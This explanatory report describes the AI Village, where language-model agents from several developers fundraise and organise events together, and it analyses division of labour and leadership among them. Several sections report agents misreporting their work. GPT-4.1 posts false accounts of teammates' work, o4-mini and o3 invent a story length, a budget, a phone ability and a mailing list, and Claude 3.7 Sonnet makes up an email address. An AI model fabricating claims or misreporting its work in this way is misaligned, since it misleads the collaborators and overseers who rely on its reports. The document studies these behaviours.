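# Division of labor and emergent leadership in agent teams that mix model families

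## What is a mixed-model agent village, and how do its agents work together?

A language model is a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a computer and a chat, and chooses its next action. In a mixed-model agent village, agents from rival developers share a chat and work on common projects for weeks or months. A model family is all the models from one developer, such as Anthropic's Claude models, OpenAI's GPT and o-series, Google's Gemini, Moonshot AI's Kimi, or DeepSeek's models of the same name. A team is mixed if its agents come from more than one family, and single-family otherwise.

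The AI Village (the Village) is a public project of this kind. The nonprofit Sage has run it since April 2025 under the name AI Digest. AI Digest's staff, the organisers, set the goals and choose which models take part, and anyone can watch the agents on the project's website. A typical goal is to organise an event or raise money for charity. The organisers post each goal to the whole group and mostly leave the agents to work out who does what.

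Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the AI 2027 forecast, pitched the idea for the AI Village to Sage in August 2024 and later gave $100,000 to lengthen the agents' working day. Most tests of AI give a model a problem that somebody has already reduced to a manageable size. In *My pitch for the AI Village* (2025), Kokotajlo argued that the Village shows how agents cope when nobody does this for them, which was much of its appeal to him.

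### What each agent has to work with

According to Adam Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* (2026), each agent gets its own Linux computer with internet access and may install any program on it. Each agent also has a Google Workspace account, which includes email, and an account on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, where the agents keep their projects in one common space. It can post in the group chat, and it has a memory made up of notes it writes for itself and rereads. These notes carry over between sessions and between goals.

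The organisers set a goal by posting it in the chat, and a reminder of it stays in each agent's prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. In 2026 they usually posted a new goal on a Monday. After that they try not to interfere. Binksmith estimates that they send perhaps one to four steering messages a week, some about technical faults and some to correct agents that have misread the goal. Agents need the organisers' approval before they contact people who have not written to them first. Members of the public could also write in the chat until the organisers closed it to them in mid-2025.

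The scaffold is the software that gives a model its prompt, tools and memory and manages turn-taking. It is nearly the same for every agent, but the exceptions matter when comparing model families. Gemini agents get extra reminders to look up a button's position before clicking it and to make one tool call at a time. DeepSeek-V3.2 cannot process images. The organisers gave it a text command line instead of a view of the screen, so it sometimes has to ask teammates to do jobs that need a mouse. If DeepSeek-V3.2 delegates more tasks than its teammates do, its text-only setup may be part of the reason.

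### One agent's cycle

Agents in the Village take one action per prompt. The Village's server sends the model a prompt that contains, in order, the organisers' text on the agent's situation, tools and current goal; the agent's memory; and recent chat messages, along with the agent's own latest actions and the thoughts it wrote down as it took them. The model replies by picking one tool, which lets it click at given coordinates, type a line, run a command or send a message. The server carries out the choice, takes a screenshot if the agent is using its computer, and sends a new prompt with the result. For example, an agent that has offered to make the sign-up form for a park cleanup opens a form builder, adds a field for names, misses a button and tries again. When the form works, the agent takes one more action to post the link in the chat.

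After 40 actions, the scaffold encourages the agent to save notes on whatever it wants to keep. The server adds them to the end of the agent's memory, and a new session begins. Once the memory grows past a set length, the agent has to condense it.

Agents can lose information at this step. Binksmith gives the example of an agent that stops noting down that it has a Twitter account and never tweets again. Christine Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, writes in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (2026) that an agent may forget a piece of work and do it again. It may also keep a conclusion but lose the doubts that went with it, so that in every later session a note such as "I checked the document" reads as settled fact, however thin the check was. A search tool partly remedies these losses by letting agents ask a question about a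 range of dates, which another AI answers from the chat transcript of that period.

Because the agents' notes are kept when the goal changes, an agent that ran the last project can start the next one with a written record of having run it. The teammates who followed it can also have a record of this in their own notes.

### What teammates can see

An agent's prompt contains its teammates' chat messages but none of their computer actions. If one agent makes a sign-up form, the others can open it only after its maker posts a link, puts the file in a shared folder, or adds it to the shared code repository. A teammate who reads "the form is live" can't see the maker's screen to check whether that is true.

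The agents do a large amount of unseen work. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* (2026), an export of the project's records for researchers, holds about 1.14 million turns of computer use and about 123,000 chat messages, including those from humans. That is roughly nine turns of computer use per message.

Agents have not always handled this constraint sensibly. In a 2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*, Binksmith recalled that the early agents wrote long Google documents and then struggled to share them, although they could have posted the same text in the chat. When he pointed this out, the agents agreed to ban Google Docs and switched to LibreOffice, an office program on their own machines, which left their teammates unable to open the files.

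### From four agents to 27

*Introducing the AI Village* (Binksmith, 2025), the first announcement, presented four agents that shared one goal. Two were Claude models and two were from OpenAI, so the team mixed two model families from the first day. Gemini 2.5 Pro joined on 24 April 2025, according to AI Digest's online timeline. *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (Tekofsky, 2026), a review by one of the organisers, gives the numbers for the rest of that year.

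| Period | Agents | Hours each weekday | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 4 | 2 | Tekofsky |
| July to September 2025 | 7 | 3 | Tekofsky |
| October to December 2025 | 10 | 4 to 5 | Tekofsky |
| June 2026 | more than 15 | 4 | Binksmith |
| August 2026 | 27 | 8 | Kozobarich |

The Village grew from eight agent-hours a day to 216. Agents also had more work to do to keep track of one another, because the number of possible pairs rose from six with four agents to 351 with 27.

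New models join as developers release them. Kimi K2.6, for instance, joined in the last days of a spring 2026 fundraiser (AI Digest, *More capable AI, less money raised*, 2026). Agents leave less often, sometimes because the developer shuts the model down. The organisers have also retired a few that could not use the tools or kept disrupting their teammates, so the later teams don't include the worst collaborators.

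By June 2026 the organisers usually split the chat into two rooms, #best for the most capable model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind plus the best open-source model, and #rest for everyone else. Binksmith says this was done to watch the newest models deal with each other without distraction from weaker ones, and to see how older and smaller models get on. At the end of June the agents in the two rooms were working on different goals, according to an AI-written summary on AI Digest's site. The arrangement later changed, and on 5 November 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro was in a room named #general, according to its own notes, reproduced in AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026).

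The split limits what we can learn about model families. #best has only one agent per developer, so a habit of its Claude agent could come from Claude models in general, from that particular model, or from the notes the agent has accumulated.

### Recognising leadership, deference and missed work

Suppose four agents, A to D, are organising the park cleanup. Agent A posts: "B takes the permit, C the flyer, D the sign-up form. Report at noon." A is bidding for a coordinating role, in which an agent proposes plans, assigns tasks or settles disputes for the team, with or without a title. If B, C and D start on those jobs, A holds the role, and if the organisers did not appoint A, this is emergent leadership. If the others carry on as before, A has only written a plan. Counting plans in the chat would therefore overstate how much leadership occurs.

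Deference means acting on a teammate's claim or instruction without checking it. For example, C defers if B posts that the city has granted the permit for Saturday and C puts Saturday on the flyer without opening the permit. If C opens the permit first, C is not deferring, even though the chat and the flyer are the same. The two cases can be distinguished only by C's computer log.

Duplicated work is easier to spot. For example, C and D might each build a sign-up form without mentioning the other's. An agent might also ignore a teammate, as when D posts that the park closes at four and A announces a five o'clock start a few minutes later. The set-up can cause either lapse. D cannot take account of a form that C never posted, and D's warning may have dropped out of A's prompt when A saved its notes and began a new session. Outside researchers will have trouble telling whether the set-up was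 the cause, because AI Digest leaves the exact prompts out of the dataset, though it may release them separately to vetted researchers.

Real cases are seldom this clear-cut. During a November 2026 project to count the world's AI agents, Kimi K2.6 asked permission before starting new lines of work and answered "standing by" until someone gave it a "GO", according to AI Digest's *Kimi K2.6* (2026). This looks much like deference, but an agent that waits for approval may still check what it is told. Kimi K2.6's own notes from 20 November name a lead for the project, but the label alone does not show whether the organisers appointed that agent or the other agents just started following it.

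### How far to trust the records

The Village's records are unusually full but uneven in quality. The best are the public logs and the organisers' own posts. The logs contain the chat, the agents' notes and each step taken on each computer, with screenshots. The chat is often direct evidence of teamwork, since an agent can assign a task simply by sending a message. The screenshots are better evidence of whether anyone then did the task. AI Digest advises researchers to treat an agent's account of events as a claim and to check it against the screenshots.

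Staff posts add judgement and context, but they are selective. Binksmith writes that the organisers can report only a fraction of the activity and that they miss a great deal. The episodes in the posts are probably more striking than what happens in an average week. Comparisons over time also need care, because the organisers have changed the prompts, tools and memory system. They list those changes in a log that comes with the dataset.

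The AI-written summaries on the website are weaker evidence. They give a rough idea of what happened in a given week, but the model that writes them isn't shown the agents' computer sessions. AI Digest calls them secondary for that reason, and the site labels each one as possibly inaccurate. A summary that credits one agent with a finished website may only repeat that agent's own claim in the chat.

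The posts that agents publish about themselves are the weakest evidence. In *How 12 AI Agents Collaborated to Raise $205 for Doctors Without Borders*, posted on a programmers' site, gemini-3-1-pro wrote that the team was collaborating "entirely on our own". The agents did write their own scripts and run their own web pages, but the organisers set the goals, supply the accounts and occasionally send corrections. An agent's memory is similarly weak evidence, even though it is stored in the logs, because it proves only what the agent wrote down.

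Even with better records, nobody could tell a model's traits from accidents of its past, because the Village runs a single copy of each model, with a single memory history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, filled its notes with reports of software bugs and came to expect a bug behind every misplaced click. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy would have done the same. The one exception so far is a second Claude Opus 4.5, which the organisers added to test a different scaffold. Over four months they noticed no major difference in competence between the two copies, which is mildly reassuring about the scaffold but is little evidence about the other models. Tekofsky calls the Village "an existence proof, not a controlled experiment", meaning that it can show that a behaviour happens, but not how often it would happen again.

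Any statement about a model family is based on a small number of agents. Of the 19 models that took part in 2025, eight came from OpenAI, seven from Anthropic, two from Google, and one each from DeepSeek and xAI. Claims about how Gemini agents behaved that year are therefore based on two agents, and claims about DeepSeek on one.

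## Who did what when the agents raised money for charity?

The Village has held two charity fundraisers. The first, in spring 2025, raised $1,984, of which $1,481 went to Helen Keller International, which provides vitamin A supplements, and $503 to the Malaria Consortium. In spring 2026, a team of newer models raised $510 for Doctors Without Borders (MSF). The job was nearly the same both times, so the campaigns allow a rough comparison of what the agents from each model family took on.

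### Choosing a charity

The organisers posted the first goal on 2 April 2025, asking the four agents (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-4o) to choose a charity together and raise as much money as they could for it. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* gives the organisers' account of what followed. AI Digest's profile pages for the agents add detail, though their narratives are AI-written.

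The agents picked Helen Keller International on the first day. According to AI Digest's *o1*, o1 looked through the top charities of GiveWell, which compares charities by how much good they do per dollar, and put the cost of saving a life with vitamin A at about $3,500. Claude 3.7 Sonnet compiled impact figures for several GiveWell charities, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote documents comparing the options.

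GPT-4o preferred the World Wildlife Fund. AI Digest's *GPT-4o* reports that the model spent hours trying to share a Google document, typing in email addresses one at a time, while its teammates chose a charity. If that is right, GPT-4o may have failed to persuade them mostly because it was busy with the document.

The agents then added the Malaria Consortium, which o1's notes list as the option for European donors. They set a target of $3,500 for each charity, their estimate of the cost of saving one life. They finished at 28% of the combined target, according to *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, their closing appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum.

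### The agreed split: one platform each

The agents divided the publicity work by social media platform. o1 took Reddit, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran the Twitter account it had set up.

o1 planned to comment on other people's threads until it had enough karma, the points that Reddit users give one another, to start threads of its own in relevant forums. Reddit suspended it as a bot before it got that far. GPT-4o also tried to use Reddit and met network blocks, so the agents did not keep strictly to the split. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept tweeting, and by 23 April the account had 177 followers, according to notes reproduced in AI Digest's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Tekofsky found that hardly anyone else kept a working social media campaign going.

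Handling Reddit was the clearest example of a role that the team agreed on, but it produced almost nothing. The agents had divided up the platforms before they knew which ones they could access. GPT-4o's notes show that the team fell back on Twitter after the trouble with Reddit, which left Claude 3.7 Sonnet to do most of the publicity.

### Jobs that went to whoever managed them

Other jobs seem to have gone to the first agent that could do them. Both Claude models tried at the same time to set up a page on JustGiving, a donation site. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet got stuck at a checkbox for confirming that it was not a robot.

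Three agents worked on the press release. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sent one out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept announcing for days that it had just finished a draft, and remarked in the chat that it was repeating itself. o1 spent six days trying to email the release as an attachment, putting the subject line in the wrong field or attaching the wrong kind of file.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also hosted a question session on Twitter and posted about the campaign on the Effective Altruism Forum. Tekofsky calls it "unambiguously our top performer", though it once drafted a thank-you email to donors and made up the recipient address.

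Some of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lead may come from its early success with sign-ups. The web addresses of both donation pages contain "claude-sonnet", which suggests that a Claude model held the accounts, and the agent that holds an account is the obvious one to do the next job that needs it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also the only agent to stay for the whole campaign. The organisers replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 on 15 April, o1 with o3 on 16 April, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 24 April.

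o3 took up image-making, using the design site Canva and ChatGPT, and then had trouble getting the files to its teammates. AI Digest's *o3* adds that it set up the spreadsheet for tracking donations (the team ended up duplicating that work). It also handed out the most jobs. In AI Digest's counts for the seven agents of the 2025 team, o3 gave more instructions than it received, by about 0.4 an hour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet received slightly more than it gave, so the agent that did the most was not the one telling others what to do.

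Gemini 2.5 Pro joined for about the last two weeks and had one success that mattered to the others. It used LimeWire, a file-sharing service, to share a banner image for social media, which got round a problem all the agents kept having. As far as the organisers' account shows, nobody had given it that job.

GPT-4o was mostly inactive. It paused itself on successive days, and the organisers never found out why. Its profile shows 18 active hours in 12 days, against 30 hours in 13 days for o1. When active, it checked donation totals and drafted a list of rewards for reaching fundraising milestones. In an assessment of the team, o1 listed a tendency to pause during long tasks as one of GPT-4o's weaknesses.

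It is hard to say how much of the money any of these roles brought in. Digital Watch's *Virtual AI agents tested in social good experiment* put the total after the first week at $257. o1's last notes, from around 15 April, give $400, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's notes from 23 April give $1,678. That last figure is approximate, because the separate totals for the two charities in the same notes add up to slightly more. About 85% of the money had therefore arrived before Gemini 2.5 Pro joined, and most of that came in a little over a week. Tekofsky does not connect the jump to any particular piece of work.

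### Why the organisers put GPT-4.1 to sleep

GPT-4.1 stayed awake, unlike the agent it replaced, but it hindered the other agents. Tekofsky reports that it posted false accounts of what its teammates had done and wrote many Google documents that nobody used. It also took on tasks, such as opening a Twitter account, and then dropped them. The organisers eventually asked it to go back to sleep.

False reports are especially damaging when a team relies on its chat to know what is finished. GPT-4.1 posted many messages but did little other work. It sent 2,948 messages and started 98 computer sessions during its stay, which ended about two weeks after the fundraiser. That is about 30 messages per session, compared with 2.5 for o1. Gemini 2.5 Pro posted slightly more messages per hour than GPT-4.1, so volume alone was not the problem.

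Nobody seems to have asked GPT-4.1 to supervise. AI Digest's *GPT-4.1* describes it as the team's self-appointed compliance officer. On Day 34 it posted nearly the same message more than 40 times in half an hour, telling the others that it had paused its review because o3 had locked some email drafts. On Day 35, according to Tekofsky, the agents discovered that they each had their own computer, after believing for weeks that they shared one. That belief may partly explain why GPT-4.1 waited, since agents that think they share a machine have a reason to take turns.

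### The 2026 campaign

A year later the Village had more capable models and longer working days. *FINAL COUNTDOWN*, an appeal by the agent Gemini 3.1 Pro (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026), lists the team as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same agent's earlier post had credited 12 agents, which seems to have been the whole Village. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, whose summary of the goal is AI-written, describes the agents in the other chat room as busy with a role-playing game.

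The team mistakenly believed that the 2025 agents had raised only $232, a figure it had seen on one agent's page, and on 10 April it announced that it had beaten the record with $235. Binksmith corrected the mistake on 14 April. In *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!*, gemini-3-1-pro then told readers that the true figure was $1,984. By then, the agents had spent their original campaign period aiming for about an eighth of the real record.

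They finished with $510 from 17 donors. AI Digest attributes the drop mainly to losing the human audience that had followed the first campaign. The 2025 pages had 26 supporters in total, though some people may have given to both. The number of donors fell by about a third, while the average gift fell from about $76 to $30. With so few donors, one or two large gifts could account for much of that difference.

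The 2026 agents don't appear to have divided the platforms as the first team did. Several wrote for the same site, ClawPrint, an AI-agent blogging platform with 37 writers. According to AI Digest, Opus wrote 187,270 of the site's 187,460 comments and also made the donation page and a promotional video. AI Digest doesn't give a version number, but Claude Opus 4.7 didn't join until 17 April, so Claude Opus 4.6 probably did most of this work. Opus and GPT-5.4 may have divided the video work, since, according to the AI-written summary, GPT-5.4 published the campaign on a YouTube channel.

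Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote marketing plans and posted slogans on a 4chan-style message board for agents. In an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, it called MSF's emergency care one of the highest-impact uses of charitable donations. When the organisers later asked it to improve animal wellbeing, it again produced work in bulk, building roughly 122,700 web pages, according to AI Digest's *Claude Sonnet 4.6*.

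Most of the promotion reached other AIs, which were unlikely to donate. The agents had spent the previous week talking to agents outside the Village and kept doing so. The organisers' rule on unsolicited outreach also limited their contact with people. *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026) called the rule strict. On 14 April, the organisers added a tool for requesting approval, but a bug lost that day's requests.

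The agents saw trust as the main obstacle and put a lot of work into logs and data files meant to prove that the donation link was genuine. Kozobarich thinks this was a misjudgement. She accepts that the rules made outreach hard, but argues that the agents still spent more effort on proof than on reaching potential donors. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.7* gives her view some support. It reports that the model, after joining, published six ClawPrint essays and then another admitting that donations had not moved in seven hours.

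### What GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 did

GPT-5.4 ran the campaign's Twitter account and gained barely ten followers. It also repeatedly searched the Village's history to see what the other agents were doing. AI Digest considers this a new kind of busywork, comparable to refreshing an inbox to avoid being given another task. Despite these searches, the team kept believing the incorrect $232 record until Binksmith stepped in.

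Some of GPT-5.4's other checking was more useful. According to AI Digest's *GPT-5.4*, it retested the donation links before making each claim about them. After the campaign closed, it changed "are raising money" to "raised money" on dozens of pages. Testing the links made sense because a broken one could have cost the team donations. The benefit of repeatedly searching the team's own chat is less clear.

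Gemini 3.1 Pro published articles on Dev.to, a site for programmers, and on ClawPrint. It tried and failed to post on Hacker News and LessWrong, two discussion sites with mostly human readers. It also pitched the story to journalists until an organiser reminded it of the outreach rule.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also kept a long list of discussion threads to avoid. The organisers found that it had a sensible reason for noting these threads, since it had noticed that the agents on these sites were mostly talking to themselves. When it later condensed its memory, the note turned into a warning about "context collapse within the simulation".

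The original observation would have helped the whole team, since so much of the campaign consisted of agents posting to other agents. But Gemini 3.1 Pro recorded it in its private memory, where its teammates couldn't read it.

Kimi K2.6 joined on 22 April, in the last days of the campaign. On its first day, it published five ClawPrint articles on verification and trust, according to its profile. AI Digest found that it achieved nothing notable and quickly picked up the group's bad habits, posting heavily on agents' message boards and then waiting.

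### Which roles recurred within a family

| Year | Agent | Main role | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Donation page, Twitter, press release, question session | Completed all four |
| 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Many of the same tasks | Failed to set up a donation page; got stuck on the press release |
| 2025 | o1 | Reddit | Reddit suspended it |
| 2025 | GPT-4o | Checking totals | Kept pausing |
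| 2025 | GPT-4.1 | Reports and audits | Wrote false reports and unused documents |
| 2025 | o3 | Images, donation tracker | Made images but struggled to share them |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | File sharing | Found a way to share a banner |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Donation page, video, ClawPrint | Set up the page; posted mostly to other AIs |
| 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Marketing plans, posts | Wrote a great deal, much of it for other AIs |
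| 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Twitter, link checks, monitoring | Gained about ten followers; kept claims accurate |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Articles | Published on Dev.to; failed on LessWrong and Hacker News |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | ClawPrint essays, from mid-April | Saw no donations follow |
| 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | ClawPrint articles, last days only | Achieved nothing notable |

A Claude model set up the donation page in both years, and Claude models produced much of the public material. Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted many of the same jobs as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but failed at most of them. The Claude agents may therefore have tended to choose similar jobs, while their success depended on the particular model. This interpretation is based on five models and two campaigns.

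AI Digest also says that Sonnet models excel on social media while GPT models don't. It compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Twitter following in 2025 with GPT-5.4's in 2026, when far fewer people were watching. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the evidence is the quality of its slogans, but nobody has shown that these won over any donors. o1's failure on Reddit adds little support, because Reddit banned it for being a bot, whereas GPT-5.4 failed to attract followers.

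Of the five OpenAI agents, only GPT-4o paused. GPT-4.1 would not stop posting, and o3 worked on its images. Checking on the campaign or on teammates is more likely to be a shared habit, since GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all spent time on it. But their results were very different, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from Anthropic, also spent its last days verifying donation totals.

The two Gemini agents shared no obvious role. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved a technical problem for its teammates, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly wrote and posted. Kimi K2.6 was the only agent from its family and had just a few days on the campaign. It quickly adopted the group's habits, which suggests that what an agent does can depend on the team it joins as well as on who built it.

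## Who took charge when the agents organised public events?

A public event takes more coordination than a fundraiser because it needs one place, one time and somebody there to run it, whereas several agents can promote the same donation page in their own ways. Between May 2025 and June 2026, the Village's agents took on at least three public events: a story reading in San Francisco, a park clean-up in New York and an evening showcase in San Francisco.

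### The first day of "Resonance"

After the 2025 fundraiser, the organisers let the four agents choose their next goal. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the agents wanted to write an interactive story. The organisers hinted that this was rather modest for a team of leading models, and the agents combined it with a suggestion from Twitter to hold a gathering of 100 people. In mid-May the goal became "Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person".

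The agents split the work within hours. GPT-4.1 wrote the story, "Resonance", in the chat, with three points where the audience votes on what happens next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned it into Google Slides, and Gemini 2.5 Pro made pictures with an image generator. o3 started looking for a venue in the Bay Area, using a budget it had invented.

Parts of this seemingly sensible division of labour soon failed. GPT-4.1 left the Village about a week later. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, an AI-written log of the goal, the others then found only fragments of a draft in their shared folder, spread over several documents. The slides never included Gemini's pictures.

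GPT-4.1's replacement, o4-mini, tried to take a coordinating role on its first day. It began organising the venue search and told the team that the story was about 4,500 words long, although it had never opened the story. Binksmith told it to stop making things up because this would confuse the other agents. The organisers replaced o4-mini with Claude Opus 4 within days, so the team had little time to follow its lead or ignore it.

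### Eight emails in 26 days

Finding a venue was o3's main task, but AI Digest counted only one email from o3 to a venue over 26 days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sent three, and Claude Opus 4 sent four despite joining late.

The email count leaves out some of o3's work. According to the AI-written log, o3 also searched the San Francisco parks department's website for free venues. It found a 280-seat hall that required an application 30 days ahead, but there is no record of one in the log.

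Sonnet negotiated with one venue by email until it learned that the price was $7,500. The agents had no money, so they looked for free venues, and Opus suggested the public library in Oakland. The library had a suitable room but closed at 5:30 on Saturdays, and the agents planned to start at seven. Other venues required permits, charity status or more notice than the agents could give.

The library did not answer the agents' emails, and Opus concluded that somebody would have to phone. None of the agents could speak. Opus recognised that it could not make the call, and Sonnet emailed the organisers to ask them to do it. o3 insisted that it was the team's caller and was handling the matter. A visitor offered to phone before the organisers intervened.

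An agent can be responsible for a task, or direct other agents in it, without getting it done. o3 was responsible for the venue search from the first day. It also gave other agents instructions, such as telling Sonnet to look up a 93-person mailing list that o3 had made up. In AI Digest's count of instructions in the 2025 team, o3 likewise gave more than it received. But the two Claude agents sent seven of the eight emails, and none of the three agents secured a room.

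Binksmith ended the search for a venue on 10 June, eight days before the event, by telling the agents to pick a public park without a permit and concentrate on getting people to come. o3 immediately chose Dolores Park in San Francisco. In a list of results, o3 would therefore get credit for the venue, although the organiser's decision solved the problem.

### Would a Claude agent have found a venue?

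The organisers suspect that the search would have gone much better with one of the Claude agents in charge, because o3 invented a budget, a phone and a contact list, and its teammates tended to believe such claims and write them into their own memories. The Claude agents made things up less often and better understood what they could do. For the phone call, both saw that they needed help, while o3 claimed it could manage. Tekofsky later judged that Claude agents did best on nearly every goal of 2025, which also makes the organisers' guess plausible.

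The record of the search supports only part of this claim. A Claude agent would probably not have started with an imaginary budget, and the team might have turned to free venues sooner. But Sonnet and Opus could already email venues, and the seven emails they sent did not produce a booking. Sonnet also kept negotiating with a commercial venue without finding out whether the team could pay. Any agent would have faced the library's closing time and the other venues' demands for permits or charity status.

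A Claude agent in charge might have thought of an open park without waiting for Binksmith, but nothing in the organisers' account suggests that either of them was close to proposing it. Testing this would require running the goal several times from the same starting point, with o3 leading the search in some runs and a Claude agent in others, which nobody has done.

### Two agents look for a host

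With the park settled, Sonnet made a sign-up form and began advertising the event on Twitter. The form did not work at first, and Sonnet fixed it after a member of the public reported the problem. According to the log, several forms were broken, and links from o3 were cut short and did not work. Two days before the event, the agents thought nobody had signed up, but Opus then checked the form and found eight responses.

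The organisers had promised to provide someone to film the event but left the agents to find someone to run it. Opus emailed two people from the sign-up list, and both agreed. Sonnet posted a request on Twitter, and Larissa Schiavo answered it the day before the event. Schiavo worked with Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve moral consideration.

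The agents had duplicated each other's work, but this time it did little harm. They had three willing people for a job that needed one, and backups were useful so close to the event. Neither agent needed o3 or anyone else to assign the job.

In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Larissa Schiavo describes working with the team. Sonnet replied to her offer within 15 minutes with the time, the exact spot in the park and a description of her task. It was the only agent that emailed her. o3, which she found "a bit of a bossy boots", kept insisting that it could phone her, or go to the park and read the story itself.

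The preparations were still rough. Schiavo wrote three times to ask for the guide and more details, not knowing that the agents had stopped for the day. She received the slides at 6:08 on the evening of the event, 22 minutes before she was due in the park, along with a QR code that didn't work. o3's contribution that day was a poster, which AI Digest describes as a solid block of yellow.

On 18 June, Schiavo read the story aloud and counted the votes. One choice led to a slide that made no sense, so she asked the agents in the chat to fix it, and they edited the slides while the audience waited. Schiavo says that Sonnet helped most, while the organisers and the AI-written log credit Opus with the correction. The log also differs from Schiavo's account of what the audience chose at the second vote, so it is not strong evidence. On either account, a Claude agent did most of the repair.

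AI Digest counted 23 people in the park. Schiavo estimates about 25 and writes that she knew most of them, including her fiancé and a manager at Eleos. Some of them may have heard about the event from the Village itself, since both drew on the same circle of people interested in AI safety. Even so, Sonnet's tweets may have increased attendance more by reaching Schiavo than by reaching the other attendees directly.

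### A park clean-up that volunteers organised

In the second week of February 2026, the organisers gave a larger team the goal "Adopt a park and get it cleaned!". The agents studied residents' complaints to their cities about litter and picked Devoe Park in the Bronx and Mission Dolores Park in San Francisco.

AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*, another AI-written log, names no agent that ran the project. Several agents asked for human helpers at both parks and got no response for days. The team built systems for signing up volunteers and collecting evidence, but struggled for hours with its Google sign-up form. The agents couldn't work out which of them had made the form or how to read the responses, and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly posted links that did not work. Several agents worked on the form but none was clearly responsible for it, unlike in the 2025 venue search, where one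 agent was responsible for a task and did little of it.

The lack of an owner may also help explain a worse mistake. The team's documents gave the wrong address for Devoe Park and would have sent volunteers to another park three miles away. Gemini 3 Pro noticed this on the fourth day of a five-day project, apparently without being told to check the address. By then the error had spread through most of the project, and the agents corrected dozens of files. An agent with no title can therefore do a job that everyone depends on.

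The agents did make one important decision together, which was to postpone the San Francisco clean-up and concentrate on the one in the Bronx. San Francisco's parks department wanted three to four weeks' notice, and at that point only three people had signed up for Mission Dolores in San Francisco, compared with six for Devoe in the Bronx.

Volunteers took over much of the remaining coordination. One, bearsharktopus-dev, promoted the project on Tumblr and put together a group of four. Others confirmed their plans on the project's GitHub page. On the last day of the goal, bearsharktopus-dev joked there that the robots still had to work out that everyone was coming on Saturday at noon. The cleaning volunteers had evidently agreed on the time among themselves before the agents realised.

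Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the agents' own publicity, an article about why parks get dirty, had attracted one of the San Francisco volunteers. The project's first documented clean-up, which no agent had planned, took place during the week in Philadelphia, where bearsharktopus-dev cleaned a park and sent in photographs.

By Friday, 13 people had signed up, ten of them for Devoe Park. The log ends that day, the day before the clean-up, so it doesn't record turnout. According to AI Digest, the agents published a guide for other organisers about a week later and described it as based on "real experience" at Devoe Park. This suggests that the clean-up went ahead, but the agents wrote that description themselves, and it doesn't include a turnout figure.

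### The June 2026 showcase

On 8 June 2026 the organisers posted the goal "Organize an event!" in the #best room. The team was GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6. This time the organisers also assigned Schiavo, an experienced human event organiser, to help the agents from the first day.

According to the AI-written log from AI Digest, GPT-5.5 immediately proposed a "Human × AI Field Day" and Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a showcase and meetup. The agents merged the two ideas before Schiavo joined the conversation. She then offered them two venues, and they unanimously chose The Fold, which holds about 150 people. Schiavo signed the rental agreement, and by mid-afternoon the event had a paid venue, a date and a sign-up page.

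The 2025 team had failed to find a venue in 26 days. The newer models were more capable, but they didn't have to search, negotiate or pay. So the quick booking shows how a human with local contacts and access to money can help a team of agents, but it is weak evidence of whether GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 could have found a room.

GPT-5.5 then wrote much of the planning material, including a running order, food plans and a list of journalists. Opus 4.8 caught a wrong street number before it reached the flyers. Claude Fable 5 joined the team on the second day and tested all the event materials from the point of view of a shy guest with no technical knowledge. It found an activity that left such a guest stuck and a schedule with outdated times, and the team fixed both that day. Fable 5 also built a phone game for visitors.

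Schiavo carried out the agents' requests and also influenced their planning. When their plans had spread over too many files, she asked them to tidy up, and they cut the material down to one main document. She questioned their decision to keep QR codes off printed materials, and they reversed it within an hour. She also did the shopping and printing, and tested the equipment at the venue.

Among the agents, Opus 4.8 came closest to taking charge of the event. While Schiavo, the human host, was out on errands, it led a rehearsal in which the four original agents spoke in a fixed order and finished in under two and a half minutes. On the night of the event, Schiavo asked the agents to put instructions for running it at the top of her to-do list, and Opus 4.8 wrote them.

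Shortly before the event, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 because of a US government export control directive. The other agents used the chat to divide up the remaining jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash took on cleaning up a web page where guests could post short texts, and Opus 4.8 took on dealing with any faults. GPT-5.5 prepared a backup script and promised not to run it unless asked. According to the log, the agents still duplicated work several times that day. For example, when Schiavo wanted a one-page guide for two friends helping her, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both produced one.

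The live event was harder than the rehearsal. Opus 4.8 took 69 seconds to respond to its first cue because it was condensing its memory, and GPT-5.5 had to prompt it. Later, GPT-5.5 answered a question before Opus 4.8 could set up the planned round of answers. Kimi K2.6 twice said nothing when its turn came, and the second time Opus 4.8 covered for it and closed the round.
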